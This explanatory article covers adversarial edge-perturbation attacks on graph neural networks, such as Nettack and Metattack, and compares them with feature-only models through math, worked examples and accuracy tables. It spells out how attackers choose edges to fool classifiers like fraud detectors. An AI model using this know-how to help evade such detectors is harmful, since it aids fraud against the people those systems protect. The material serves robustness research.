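# How vulnerable graph neural networks are to adversarial edge changes, compared with traditional machine learning models

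## Graph models, feature-only models and what it means to change an edge

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for network data. It classifies each item using a representation computed from the item's own features and those of the items linked to it. Günnemann's *Graph Neural Networks* lists drug design, medical diagnosis and fake-news detection among the uses of GNNs. In some of these settings, outsiders can add links to the data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fraudsters who fake connections with high-credit customers to evade a fraud detector. Fake connections do not affect a model that reads only an item's own features, such as logistic regression, a decision-tree ensemble or an ordinary neural network, but such a model also cannot use any information in the real links.

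### A citation network as data

Much of the research concerns node classification, in which a model is given the classes of a few nodes in a graph and predicts the rest. A standard test case is Cora, a network of research papers. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) used a version with 2,708 papers as nodes, 5,429 citation links as edges, and seven topics as classes. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it. Kipf and Welling trained their model with the topics of 20 papers per class, 140 in all, and measured its accuracy on 1,000 others.

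The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper. Its entry A_uv is 1 if one of the papers u and v cites the other, and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling ignored the direction of citations, so A is symmetric. The feature matrix X has a row for every paper and a column for every word. A node's degree is its number of edges, which averages about four on Cora. Only about one pair of papers in 675 has an edge, so A is mostly zeros and an attacker has far more possible edges to add than existing edges to remove.

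Papers mostly cite work from their own field. This is homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class; heterophily is the opposite tendency. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, give as heterophilous examples dating networks and fraudsters, who rarely connect to other fraudsters. The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges whose two ends have the same class:

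h = |{ {u,v} ∈ E : y_u = y_v }| / |E|

Here E is the set of edges and y_u is the class of node u. The value of h depends partly on the number of classes. If every node had exactly one neighbour in each class, h would be 1/2 with two classes and 1/7 with seven, although neither graph has any homophily. Platonov and colleagues recommend a version that corrects for this. Edges can still be informative when homophily is low. If nearly every edge in a dating network joins a man and a woman, a node's class can be predicted from a neighbour's. Edges help a classifier when the classes of neighbours are related in a regular way, and an attacker can disrupt that relation.

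Most machine-learning models expect input of a fixed shape. Logistic regression takes a row with the same columns for every item, and an image network takes a grid in which each pixel has its neighbours in the same positions. But a paper may have one link or a hundred, in no particular order. One could append a paper's row of A to its words and use an ordinary classifier, but each new paper would add a column, and renumbering the papers would change the input without changing the network. GNNs avoid these problems by combining the neighbours with an operation that accepts any number of them in any order, such as a sum or a mean.

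### The same layer with edges and without

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, the most studied GNN, does this with one formula per layer:

H' = σ(ÂHW)

H holds the current representation of every node, one row each, and starts out as X. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts and all nodes share. σ is a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers by zero. Â is a rescaled version of A. To obtain it, one adds a 1 at each place on the diagonal, so that every node counts as its own neighbour, and then scales the entries by degree. With d̃ for a node's degree plus one,

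Â_uv = 1 / √(d̃_u · d̃_v) if u = v or an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise.

The layer multiplies every node's vector by the same weights, replaces the result with a degree-weighted average over the node and its neighbours, and applies the nonlinear function. If a paper has three links, each to a paper that also has three, its own vector and those of its neighbours all get the weight 1/√(4·4), or a quarter. If one neighbour had 99 links instead, that neighbour's weight would be 1/√(4·100), or a twentieth. Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers and ended with a softmax, which turns scores into class probabilities. The prediction for a paper therefore draws on the words of papers up to two links away.

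Without Â, the formula becomes H' = σ(HW), which is a layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the ordinary neural network that processes each row separately. A GCN on a graph without edges computes the same thing, because only the ones on the diagonal remain, which makes Â the identity matrix. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) reports that, in experiments on cancer data, GNN performance converged to that of the MLP once every edge was removed. A GCN that loses its edges only after training is a different case, because training fitted its W to averaged features.

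Kipf and Welling ran both versions of the network on Cora. The MLP classified 55.1% of the test papers correctly and the GCN 81.5%. A paper's words are weak evidence of its topic when a model has to weigh 1,433 words and has only 20 labelled papers per topic to learn from. The GCN's averaging pools a paper's words with those of linked papers, which probably share its topic. One round of averaging achieves much of the gain. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports 53% for a one-layer network without edges, which amounts to logistic regression, and 71% for one with edges; with two layers, accuracy is 56% without edges and 80% with them. Edges help less when the features are strong. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of synthetic data in which the classes lie so far apart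 that a linear classifier separates them perfectly without using the edges.

Older graph methods fall between the MLP and the GCN because they use edges, but without a neural network that mixes features along them. Label propagation uses the edges and the known labels but no features. It repeats the update F ← αD^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2)F + (1−α)Y, where F holds the current class scores, Y holds the known labels, D has the degrees on its diagonal, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each update spreads scores along the edges and adds the known labels back in. DeepWalk takes random walks through the graph and learns a vector for each node that predicts which nodes appear near it. A separate model then does the classification. Iterative classification does use features, and gives logistic regression the neighbours' current labels as additional inputs. The same family includes belief propagation, in which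 neighbours exchange class probabilities, and spectral clustering, which groups nodes by the eigenvectors of a matrix built from A.

Kipf and Welling's results for these methods, in percent of test papers correct on Cora and two other citation networks, were as follows.

| Method | Reads features | Reads edges | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | yes | no | 55.1 | 46.5 | 71.4 |
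| Label propagation | no | yes | 68.0 | 45.3 | 63.0 |
| DeepWalk | no | yes | 67.2 | 43.2 | 65.3 |
| Iterative classification | yes | yes | 75.1 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| GCN | yes | yes | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |

Models that use only links are more accurate than models that use only words on Cora, about as accurate on Citeseer and less accurate on Pubmed. The GCN is 26.4 points more accurate than the MLP on Cora but only 7.6 points more accurate on Pubmed, so an attacker has to lower the GCN's accuracy much less on Pubmed to bring it down to the MLP's.

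### Attacks through the edges

An edge perturbation is the addition or removal of edges in the input graph. If A' is the perturbed matrix, the budget Δ limits the number of changes:

Σ_{u<v} |A_uv − A'_uv| ≤ Δ

The attacker looks for the edge changes within the budget that do the most damage. These are very different from random noise. In the cancer experiments of *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, performance stayed stable until random deletion had removed about 30% of the edges, whereas Günnemann remarks that a chosen perturbation can have a dramatic effect. Finding the most damaging changes by brute force is rarely practical, because there are about 6.7 trillion ways to make just two changes on Cora. Attackers therefore use gradients or similar shortcuts, often on a surrogate model that they train themselves as a stand-in when the real model is unknown or too hard to optimise against.

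A budget can apply to the whole graph or to a single node. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, used both kinds. One set of attacks could change 5% of all edges, while attacks on a single node could make as many changes as the node has edges. The second budget is enough to cut a paper with four links off from all its neighbours. Gosch and colleagues object that such a change may alter the paper's most likely true class (a semantic change), in which case a model that changes its prediction is not making a mistake. A person can check that an altered image still shows the same thing, but nobody can inspect a large graph in that way. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), who carried out the first study of such attacks on GNNs in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, tried to keep their changes unnoticeable by allowing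 only those that barely alter the degree distribution. This is a weak safeguard for meaning because, as Gosch and colleagues point out, one can rewire an entire graph by swapping endpoints between pairs of edges without changing the degree distribution at all.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes the data given to a trained, fixed model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before the model trains on it. In both cases the attacker wants the model f_θ(A', X) to perform badly. The weights θ come from training on the clean A under evasion and on A' under poisoning. Poisoning is harder to compute because each candidate change to the graph also changes the weights. On Cora, the unlabelled papers and their citations are in the graph throughout training, which is called transductive learning. Zügner and colleagues argue that an attack on a fixed model is unrealistic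 in this setting because someone would retrain the model on the manipulated graph. Evasion suits inductive learning, where new papers arrive after training.

A targeted attack aims to change the model's prediction for one chosen node, while an untargeted attack aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph. Some researchers prefer "local" and "global", because elsewhere in machine learning a targeted attack forces a particular wrong class. A direct attack changes edges at the target node, as when an author pads the reference list of her own paper. An influencer attack changes edges only at other nodes, such as a paper that the target cites. This can work against a two-layer GCN because its prediction for a node uses information from nodes up to two edges away. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) cautions that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite arbitrary edges,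 which may not be possible in practice. In a citation graph, for example, an author can add references to a new paper but cannot delete anybody else's.

### What "more vulnerable" can mean

Changing edges at test time cannot change an MLP's predictions. Poisoning the edges has no effect either, provided that no feature was computed from the graph, as a paper's citation count would be. Influencer attacks at test time have no counterpart for an MLP because, as Zügner and colleagues note, an evasion attack on a model that treats items independently can succeed only by altering the item itself. If "vulnerable" means that edge changes can alter predictions, GNNs are more vulnerable than MLPs by definition. But a model that assigned every paper to the same topic would be as immune to edge changes as an MLP, and Gosch and colleagues state formally that such a constant classifier attains the lowest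 possible adversarial loss, zero.

Comparing only the drops in accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose an attack cut a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.5% to 60%. The GCN would have lost 21.5 points and the MLP none, but the GCN would still be more accurate than the MLP, which scores 55.1%. *Less is More* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in a design that uses an MLP alongside a GCN. The design did worse than its rivals on the clean Cora graph but better at high perturbation rates.

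Results also depend on which nodes the attacker targets. Many studies choose targets from the correctly classified nodes by their margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any wrong class. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) found after more than 453,000 experiments that the choice of targets and the way the attacked model was trained can completely distort the results. The usual selection may include too few high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack. A success rate among correctly classified nodes also doesn't show how many nodes each model classified correctly before the attack. A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, since a stronger attack may succeed. As Mujkanovic and colleagues put it, attacks give only an upper bound on robustness.

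Three comparisons give the question a definite sense.

(a) One can compare the accuracy of both kinds of model on the same attacked graph. The MLP's accuracy is a fixed baseline, and if the GNN's accuracy falls below it, using the links is worse than ignoring them. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) evaluated their poisoning attack this way in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. The comparison helps someone decide whether to use the links at all. It does not measure how vulnerable the MLP is, because the attacker changes only edges, which the MLP does not use.

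(b) The attacker changes the inputs each model reads, which are the words for an MLP and the edges, the words or both for a GNN. The MLP is no longer immune in this case. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) notes that GNNs are sensitive to altered features, as other neural networks are, and also depend on edges that may be corrupted. Word changes and edge changes are hard to equate, however. Zügner and colleagues count each as one unit of the attacker's budget, but the two may not take the same effort or change a paper's meaning to the same extent.

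(c) GNNs are compared with older methods that also use edges, on the same graph and under the same attack budget. This helps test whether the weakness comes from the neural network or from relying on edges. Zügner and colleagues noted in 2018 that relying on edges could make predictions more or less robust. A prediction based on many linked nodes might be more stable than one based on a single node, but manipulating one node might also disrupt the predictions for many others. Both effects are possible in label propagation, which doesn't use a neural network.

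## How one changed edge alters a prediction

Relying on many neighbours can steady a prediction or expose it to attack, and a slightly simplified GCN makes both effects easy to calculate. Zügner and colleagues removed the nonlinear function σ between the two layers. The two weight matrices then merge into a single matrix W, and the class scores are

Z = Â²XW

A softmax still follows, but it does not change which class has the highest score. The product XW has one row per paper, containing the class scores that the paper's own words would give it. Multiplying by Â² mixes these rows, so the score of paper v for class c is a weighted sum over papers:

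Z_vc = Σ_u [Â²]_vu · (XW)_uc

Without edges, this is logistic regression. An evasion attack through the edges leaves XW constant, so the attacker can change only the weights in row v of Â². Written out, each weight is

[Â²]_vu = 1/√(d̃_v · d̃_u) · Σ_k ã_vk ã_ku / d̃_k

Here d̃ is again a node's degree plus one, and ã_vk is 1 if v and k share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers every two-step route from v to u, including those that stay in place for one step.

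Suppose the attacker adds an edge between v and a distant paper n. Row v of Â² gains an entry for n and one for each of n's neighbours, which v can now reach in two steps. The edge also raises d̃_v by one, which lowers the weights of v's old neighbours. The prediction for v therefore depends more on words from n and its neighbours and less on words from v's old neighbours. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that gives each new entry of Â² from the old entry and a few node degrees. Their attack, Nettack, uses it to compute the exact effect of each candidate edge without multiplying the matrices again.

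### A worked example

The arithmetic is simplest with one layer and a plain average in place of the degree weights. Let there be two classes, and let each node have a score computed from its own features, positive if it points to the target's true class and negative if it points to the other. The target and its two neighbours each score +1, so the average is +1. One new edge to a node that scores −4 gives

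(1 + 1 + 1 − 4) / 4 = −0.25

and the answer flips. An MLP that scores each node in the same way stays at +1.

If the attacker instead leaves the edges alone and changes the target's features until its own score is −1.5, the MLP's prediction flips. The graph model's average is (−1.5 + 1 + 1)/3, or +0.17, so its prediction stays correct. Averaging protects the target against a change in its own features, although it also exposes the target to a bad link. The table also includes a target with 20 neighbours that all score +1.

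| Attack | Own features only | Average with 2 neighbours | Average with 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| One new edge to a node at −4 | +1 | −0.25 | +0.77 |
| Six new edges to nodes at −4 | +1 | −2.33 | −0.11 |
| Own score lowered to −1.5 | −1.5 | +0.17 | +0.88 |

Five such edges would leave the target with 20 neighbours just above zero, so the attacker needs six. In general, if a node of degree d has the average s, a new neighbour with score t moves the average to

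s + (t − s)/(d + 2)

The formula puts no limit on the effect of t. Even if a target has twenty neighbours at +1, one new neighbour below −21 flips its prediction. A median would limit the effect, since the median of 1, 1, 1 and −4 is 1 and would still be 1 if the −4 were −4,000. But an attacker who changes only edges has to choose among existing nodes, so the most extreme score in the graph sets the limit in practice. On Cora, the attacker has about 2,700 candidates for every target.

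The protection against feature changes carries over to the linearised GCN. If an attacker adds word i to paper u, the gap between the target's scores for a wrong class c and the right class c* changes by

[Â²]_vu · (W_ic − W_ic*)

The effect of a word in the target's own text is multiplied by [Â²]_vv, which would be 1 in logistic regression but is at most one half for any paper with a link. Words in other papers also affect the prediction. Changing a word alters only one word of evidence, whereas adding an edge brings in the whole text of another paper. In Zügner and colleagues' tests on the linearised model, edge changes moved the scores more than word changes did. An attack that could use both needed only about three changes to cause a misclassification.

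### Whose neighbours count for more

In a single GCN layer, the damage also depends on the new neighbour's degree, because of the degree weights. Suppose the target and its two old neighbours, each of degree 2, all score +1, and the new neighbour scores −4. The new edge raises the target's degree to 3, and the three old scores contribute 0.25 + 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.83. If the new neighbour has degree 2 after the change, its weight is 0.29, so it subtracts 1.15 and flips the prediction. If it has degree 99, its weight is 0.05, so it subtracts 0.20 and the score stays positive at 0.63.

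According to Günnemann, Nettack tends to connect its target to nodes that have few edges, lie at the periphery of the graph and have features unlike the target's. Günnemann suggests that the degree weights could explain why Nettack tends to choose nodes with few edges.

The second layer complicates this explanation because a hub, whose own words count for little, also passes on the words of all its neighbours. Suppose the target has degree 3, the hub has 99 links, and the hub's 98 other neighbours have three links each. Each of the 98 then gets a weight of 1/(100·√(4·4)), or 0.0025, in the target's row of Â², for a total of 0.245. An obscure paper whose only link is to the target would get 0.265, so the hub's neighbours together are nearly as influential. The attacker still gains more from the obscure paper, because one paper with an extreme score is easier to find than a hub with 98 such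 neighbours. The neighbours' combined influence may also explain why, as Günnemann reports, Nettack tends to cut links to high-degree nodes when it removes edges, even though the single-layer weights suggest that such links hardly matter.

The target's own degree has a more direct effect. When a node has few neighbours, a new one makes up a large part of the average, which is why one edge was enough in the first example and six were needed in the second. A high degree protects a node against a fixed number of changes, but most of that protection disappears if the attacker's budget grows with degree. Six new edges are 30% of the degree of a node with 20 neighbours, while one new edge is 50% of the degree of a node with two.

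Zügner and colleagues used a budget of that kind, allowing as many changes as the target's degree plus two, because they had noticed that high-degree nodes were harder to attack. The share of correctly classified targets fell from 88% to 0.3% among nodes with one to five edges, and from 100% to 5% among nodes with at least 100. The high-degree nodes did slightly better despite facing far more changes, so a fixed budget would probably have separated the groups much more.

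### Adding edges and deleting them

In the worked example, deleting an edge has no effect because two scores of +1 have the same average as three. Deletion can do harm only if some score in the neighbourhood has the wrong sign. If the target's own score is −1.5 and its two neighbours are at +1, the average is +0.17, and removing one neighbour lowers it to −0.25. Under plain averaging, deletion can never push the target below the lowest score among itself and its neighbours, whereas an added edge can bring in the lowest score in the graph.

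Deleting links can also cause a wrong prediction. If an attacker cuts all of a paper's links, the model has only the paper's own words left. Deletion therefore works best against papers whose words are misleading and whose links had corrected the model's prediction.

In *Explainability-Based Adversarial Attack on Graphs Through Edge Perturbation*, Chanda, Gheshlaghi and Soltani (2023) compared the effects of adding and deleting edges on trained models. They used GNNExplainer, which estimates which edges a prediction depends on, to pick out important nodes. Among these nodes, they added random edges between classes and deleted random edges within classes, in varying proportions. On Cora, the GCN's error rate rose from 18.8% to 35.5% when most of the changes were additions, and to 30.4% when most were deletions. On Citeseer, it rose from 28.3% to 51.7% with mostly additions and to 39.6% with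 mostly deletions. On Pubmed, the error rate after the attack was 38.0% with mostly additions and 23.5% with mostly deletions.

The attacks that relied on additions changed the number of edges by less than 5%, and those that relied on deletions by much more. These figures may understate the true number of changes, because they compare edge counts before and after the attack, so additions and deletions cancel out. Additions may therefore be less efficient than they appear. The result also depends on where the changes are made. When Chanda and colleagues chose the nodes with another explanation method, PGExplainer, the gap between additions and deletions for the GCN on Cora shrank to 27.1% against 26.4%. For GraphSAGE, another GNN, deletions did slightly more damage there. Chanda and colleagues attribute the advantage of additions partly to the structure of the graphs. About 81% of Cora's edges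 join papers of the same class, so an attacker has to delete many of them before the neighbourhoods change much, while a few additions noticeably increase the number of edges between classes.

Linking a target to nodes of another class does not always change its prediction. As a baseline, Zügner and colleagues linked each target to random nodes of other classes, again with a budget of its degree plus two, and retrained the GCN. On a version of Cora, the GCN still classified 61% of targets correctly, down from 90%, even though most of a target's neighbours now belonged to other classes. On a network of political blogs, the share fell from 93% to 36%. The difference is probably due to the number of classes. The blogs belong to two political camps, so every false link supports the same wrong answer. On Cora, the false links are spread over six wrong topics, so the true topic can still have the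 highest score. An attacker can avoid this spread by linking the target only to nodes of one wrong class.

### How far a change travels

In the linearised GCN, an attacker can also change the target's score through edges that don't touch it. If the target and its two neighbours each score +1, and the neighbours have no other links, the two-layer weights give the target a combined score of +1.12. Linking the target to an otherwise isolated paper that scores −4 lowers the combined score to −0.09. If that paper has another neighbour that also scores −4, the combined score falls to −0.22, because the second layer includes that neighbour.

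If the attacker instead attaches the isolated paper to one of the target's neighbours, the target's score falls only to +0.41. Flipping the target's prediction takes three such papers, all attached to the same neighbour, whereas a direct attack needed only one. In experiments by Zügner and colleagues, influencer attacks also worked but needed more changes than direct ones.

A network with L layers uses Â to the power L, so each additional layer makes the target sensitive to changes one step farther away. Under plain averaging, the weights in each row still sum to 1 however many layers there are, and the target's score is the expected score at the end of an L-step random walk from the target. Each distant node has only a small share of the weight.

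One edge rarely affects predictions across a whole graph under an evasion attack. In a two-layer GCN, a new edge adds new word information to the papers at its two ends and to their neighbours, or about ten papers on a graph with an average degree of four. Papers one step further away are affected only by a slight change in the degree weights. At ten papers per edge, an attacker would need about 270 new edges to reach every paper in Cora, equal to 5% of the existing edges. Edges between hubs would reach more papers, but an edge can reach a paper without changing its predicted class.

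### When linked nodes differ

The examples so far assumed homophily, since they treated a neighbour's words as evidence for the neighbour's own class. *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) connects heterophily with robustness to structural perturbations. A natural hypothesis is that edge attacks work by making a graph less homophilous, and the averaging model offers a way to test it.

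The hypothesis holds on homophilous graphs. The harmful edges lead to nodes whose scores point to a wrong class, and those nodes usually belong to another class. As evidence, Günnemann describes how, after a Nettack attack, a node's predicted class probabilities differ more from those of its neighbours than they do for unattacked nodes. Another comparison found a change in the feature similarity of linked nodes.

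A successful edge attack does not have to reduce homophily. In a dating network that links men with women, a model learns to treat a neighbour with typically male features as evidence that a person is a woman. To make the model misclassify a woman, the attacker links her to other women, which makes the graph more homophilous.

A GCN complicates matters further because it applies the same weights to a node's own features and to those of its neighbours. Take two classes with features +1 and −1, and let a share h of each node's neighbours belong to its own class. After one round of plain averaging, a node of the first class with degree d has on average the value

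(1 + d(2h − 1)) / (d + 1)

With h = 1/4, this value is +0.25 for a node of degree 1, zero for degree 2 and −0.2 for degree 4. Two nodes of the same class can therefore pass values of opposite sign to the second layer, solely because of their degrees. A new link to a same-class node can help or harm the target, depending on that node's degree. An attacker therefore cannot choose which edges to add just from knowing that a graph is heterophilous.

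A possible remedy is to give a node's own features separate weights. GraphSAGE multiplies the node's own vector by one matrix and the mean of its neighbours' vectors by another, then adds the results. Suppose the two parts count equally in the first worked example. The bad edge lowers the neighbours' mean to −0.67, but the target's own score stays at +1, so the total is +0.33 and the prediction remains correct. If the attacker lowers the target's own score to −1.5 instead, the total is −0.5 and the prediction flips, whereas the plain average still gave the correct answer. Separate weights can thus make a model more like an MLP, more resistant to edge changes but less resistant to feature changes.

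The experiments of Chanda and colleagues give this idea mixed support. Under their attack that mostly added edges, GraphSAGE's error rate rose by 14.4 points on Cora and 16.8 on Citeseer, compared with 16.7 and 23.4 for the GCN. On Pubmed, however, GraphSAGE's error rate after the attack was 44.8%, higher than the GCN's 38.0%. The attack chose its edges separately for each model and did not hold their number constant, so the models' designs may not fully explain these differences. All three graphs are also homophilous, so the experiment cannot show whether separate weights help under heterophily.

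### When the model trains on the changed graph

Under a poisoning attack, XW is no longer constant, because the model learns W from the altered graph. All nodes share W, so a changed edge can affect predictions for papers far more than two steps away.

This is mainly how the poisoning attack that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019 works. Günnemann reports that weights trained on the attacked graph did badly even on the clean graph, while weights trained on the clean graph lost hardly any accuracy on the attacked one. The false edges therefore did their damage during training.

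The placement of the changed edges fits this account. On Cora, with a tenth of the papers used for training, more than 95% of the edges that the attack changes have at least one end among the training papers, compared with about 19% for randomly chosen pairs of papers. Once the changes amount to 25% of the edges, the average training paper shares its class with only 42% of its neighbours, while the average paper outside the training set shares its class with 70%. The model therefore trains on papers whose links are weak evidence of their class, and then has to classify papers whose links are still informative.

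The attack becomes much weaker if it cannot change edges connected to training papers. A defender can also recover much of the lost accuracy by training instead on the validation papers, a second labelled set normally used to decide when to stop training. The attack therefore depends heavily on knowing which labels the model will learn from. A direct attack on one paper depends much less on this knowledge, because it changes the evidence the model uses to classify that paper. Zügner and colleagues found that the GCN misclassified almost every target of Nettack's direct attacks, whether or not they retrained it.

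### What sensitivity bounds prove

The calculations above concern particular edges. A sensitivity bound covers all changes within a budget at once. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, defines a model's expected vulnerability as the probability, for a graph drawn at random from some distribution, that perturbations within a budget ε move the output by more than a threshold σ. For edge changes to a GCN with L layers, Abbahaddou proves that this probability is at most

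γ = P · ‖X‖₂ · ε · (1 + L·P) / σ, with P = ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂ · … · ‖W⁽ᴸ⁾‖₂

The norm ‖·‖₂ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound grows with the budget and the size of the features and weights. It holds for any attack method.

The bound omits most of the factors that mattered in the examples. It doesn't depend on degrees, classes or where an edge lies, so it is the same whether an attack concentrates on a paper with one link or one with a hundred. The graph's size affects it only through ‖X‖₂, which Abbahaddou interprets as larger graphs having more potential targets. The corresponding bound for feature changes does depend on the graph's structure. It counts walks along the edges, weighted by degree, because a changed feature can spread along more walks in a dense graph than in a sparse one.

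Such bounds can also be too loose to be informative. With two layers, weight norms of 1, a feature norm of 10, and ε and σ both equal to 1, the formula gives γ = 30. Since no probability can exceed 1, this value proves neither robustness nor vulnerability. Abbahaddou's thesis also covers the graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. The GIN's bound for feature attacks includes the largest degree in the graph, but it stays above zero even when the attack budget is zero and nothing can change.

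A low γ also needs careful interpretation. Halving both weight matrices of a two-layer GCN without bias terms divides all its scores by four. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every node and every graph, so an attacker can flip the same predictions as before. Yet γ falls to an eighth of its former value if the weight norms were 1 before halving and σ stays fixed. Whether an edge change can flip a prediction depends on how far the scores can move relative to the node's margin, which shrinks along with the weights.

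## Attacks on whole graphs, with feature-only models as the yardstick

Training a GNN and a feature-only model on the same labels and attacking the graph can show roughly how many edges an attacker has to change before the GNN becomes the less accurate of the two. Sensitivity bounds don't give this number. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes an MLP as "infinitely robust" to edge changes and takes its accuracy as the lowest acceptable result. Most experiments that allow this comparison use Metattack, the poisoning attack that Zügner and Günnemann published in 2019.

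### How Metattack chooses its edges

The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another:

minimise L_atk(f_θ*(A', X)) over A' in Φ, where θ* minimises L_train(f_θ(A', X))

The inner problem is ordinary training on the changed graph A'. The outer problem is to find the changed graph from which training produces the worst model. Φ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce. These graphs differ from the original by at most Δ edges, have no nodes without edges, and have nearly the same degree distribution as the original.

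The attacker wants to maximise the model's error on the unlabelled papers but does not know their classes. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes. One was to maximise the error on the training papers, since a model that cannot fit its training data will probably do badly elsewhere. The other was to train a model on the known labels, use it to guess the remaining ones, and maximise the error against those guesses. With 5% of edges changed, guessing labels did more damage to a GCN. Its error rate on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 papers, rose from 16.6% to 24.5%, compared with 22.0% when the attacker used only the training papers. Giving the attacker the true labels did not clearly improve the attack.

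To see which edges matter, the attacker differentiates through the whole training run. Training by gradient descent with step size α repeats the update

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A)

Each θ_t depends on the graph, so the effect of an edge on the final loss after T steps has two parts:

dL_atk/dA = ∂L_atk/∂A + (∂L_atk/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

The first term is the edge's direct effect on the predictions of a fixed model. The second is the edge's effect on the weights, which the attacker obtains by tracing the updates back to the start of training. Zügner and Günnemann call the total a meta-gradient because researchers had used the same calculation to tune settings such as the learning rate. Metattack treats the graph as another such setting and tunes it to make the model worse.

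A model with a single weight w shows why the second term matters. Each paper's score is w times the average feature of the paper and its neighbours, and training makes w equal to that average for one positive-class training paper. If the training paper and its only neighbour both have the feature +1, then w = 1, and a distant test paper whose average is +1 correctly scores +1. Now the attacker links the training paper to a paper with the feature −4. The training paper's average becomes (1 + 1 − 4)/3 = −0.67, so w = −0.67, and the test paper's score also becomes −0.67, although nothing near it has changed. If w had stayed fixed, the new edge would not have affected the test paper's score.

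Edges are either present or absent, so the attacker cannot take small gradient steps. Metattack instead gives each pair of nodes the score

S(u,v) = g_uv · (1 − 2A_uv)

where g_uv is the meta-gradient for the pair, with its sign set so that positive values mean more damage. The factor in brackets is +1 for a missing edge and −1 for an existing one, so a high score marks a promising addition or deletion. The attacker flips the highest-scoring pair that the constraints allow, retrains a linearised GCN for 100 steps, recalculates all the scores and repeats. A 5% budget on Cora-ML takes about 400 rounds. The method is greedy, since it considers one flip at a time, and approximate, since a gradient describes a tiny change and a flip is a large one.

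Zügner and Günnemann also ran a version without the second term. At 5%, it raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML only to 17.2%, so nearly all of the full attack's damage depends on accounting for how the changed graph affects training.

It is less clear what the chosen edges have in common. About 81% of the changes on Cora-ML were additions, and most of these joined papers of different classes. But an attack that used every true label to randomly add edges between classes and delete edges within them raised the error only to 18.0%. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* that perturbed edges lie on more of the graph's shortest paths than clean edges do, with average scores of 0.0037 and 0.0013 on this measure. Random perturbations scored 0.0036, however, so the measure probably picks up any edge that joins distant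 parts of a graph, harmful or not.

Metattack also assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. Zügner and Günnemann tested an attacker who could see only 30% of the nodes, consisting of the labelled papers and some of the nodes around them. With a 10% budget, this attacker raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 21.2%, compared with 34.5% for one who saw the whole graph. On Citeseer, the restricted attack raised the GCN's error only from 28.5% to 28.7%.

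### Where the GCN falls behind

The 2019 experiments included one comparison with a feature-only model, a logistic regression on the words of Citeseer papers. Changing 5% of the edges, or about 190 citations, lowered the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.4% and that of a second GNN, the column network, from 71.7% to 67.8%. Both GNNs were more accurate than the logistic regression before the attack and less accurate afterwards. Zügner and Günnemann plot the logistic regression's accuracy without stating its value, but these results imply that it lies between 67.8% and 71.5%.

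The GCN therefore led by at most 3.7 points before the attack. The attack did real damage, but it only had to erase this small lead. In Kipf and Welling's experiments, which used 20 labelled papers per class, the GCN led an MLP on Citeseer by 23.8 points. Zügner and Günnemann labelled 10% of the papers, about 35 per class, and kept only the largest connected part of the graph. Extra labels help a feature-only model more than a GCN, because the GCN can already compensate for weak word evidence by averaging over neighbours.

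In *β-GNN*, Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025) compared an MLP with several GNNs on four graphs: Cora, Pubmed, Chameleon and Squirrel. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of linked Wikipedia pages in which only 23% and 22% of links, respectively, join pages of the same class. They trained all the models on the same 10% of nodes, used another 10% for validation, and ran Metattack with budgets of 10% and 20% of the edges. The table also includes the older Citeseer result. All accuracies are percentages.

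| Graph | Feature-only model | GCN, clean graph | GCN, attacked graph | GCN falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer (2019) | 67.8 to 71.5 | 71.5 | 65.4 at 5% | by 5% |
| Pubmed (2025) | 84.4 | 87.1 | 81.2 at 10%, 77.2 at 20% | before 10% |
| Cora (2025) | 62.3 | 83.6 | 74.8 at 10%, 58.7 at 20% | between 10% and 20% |
| Chameleon (2025) | 48.5 | 67.4 | 53.4 at 10%, 51.5 at 20% | not by 20% |
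| Squirrel (2025) | 33.7 | 58.4 | 47.5 at 10%, 42.7 at 20% | not by 20% |

The MLP's measured accuracy varied by about a percentage point between attack levels, presumably from randomness in training. If the GCN's accuracy fell linearly between the measured budgets, it would drop to the MLP's level once the attack had changed about 4.5% of edges on Pubmed (roughly 2,000 added or deleted citations) and 17% on Cora (roughly 860).

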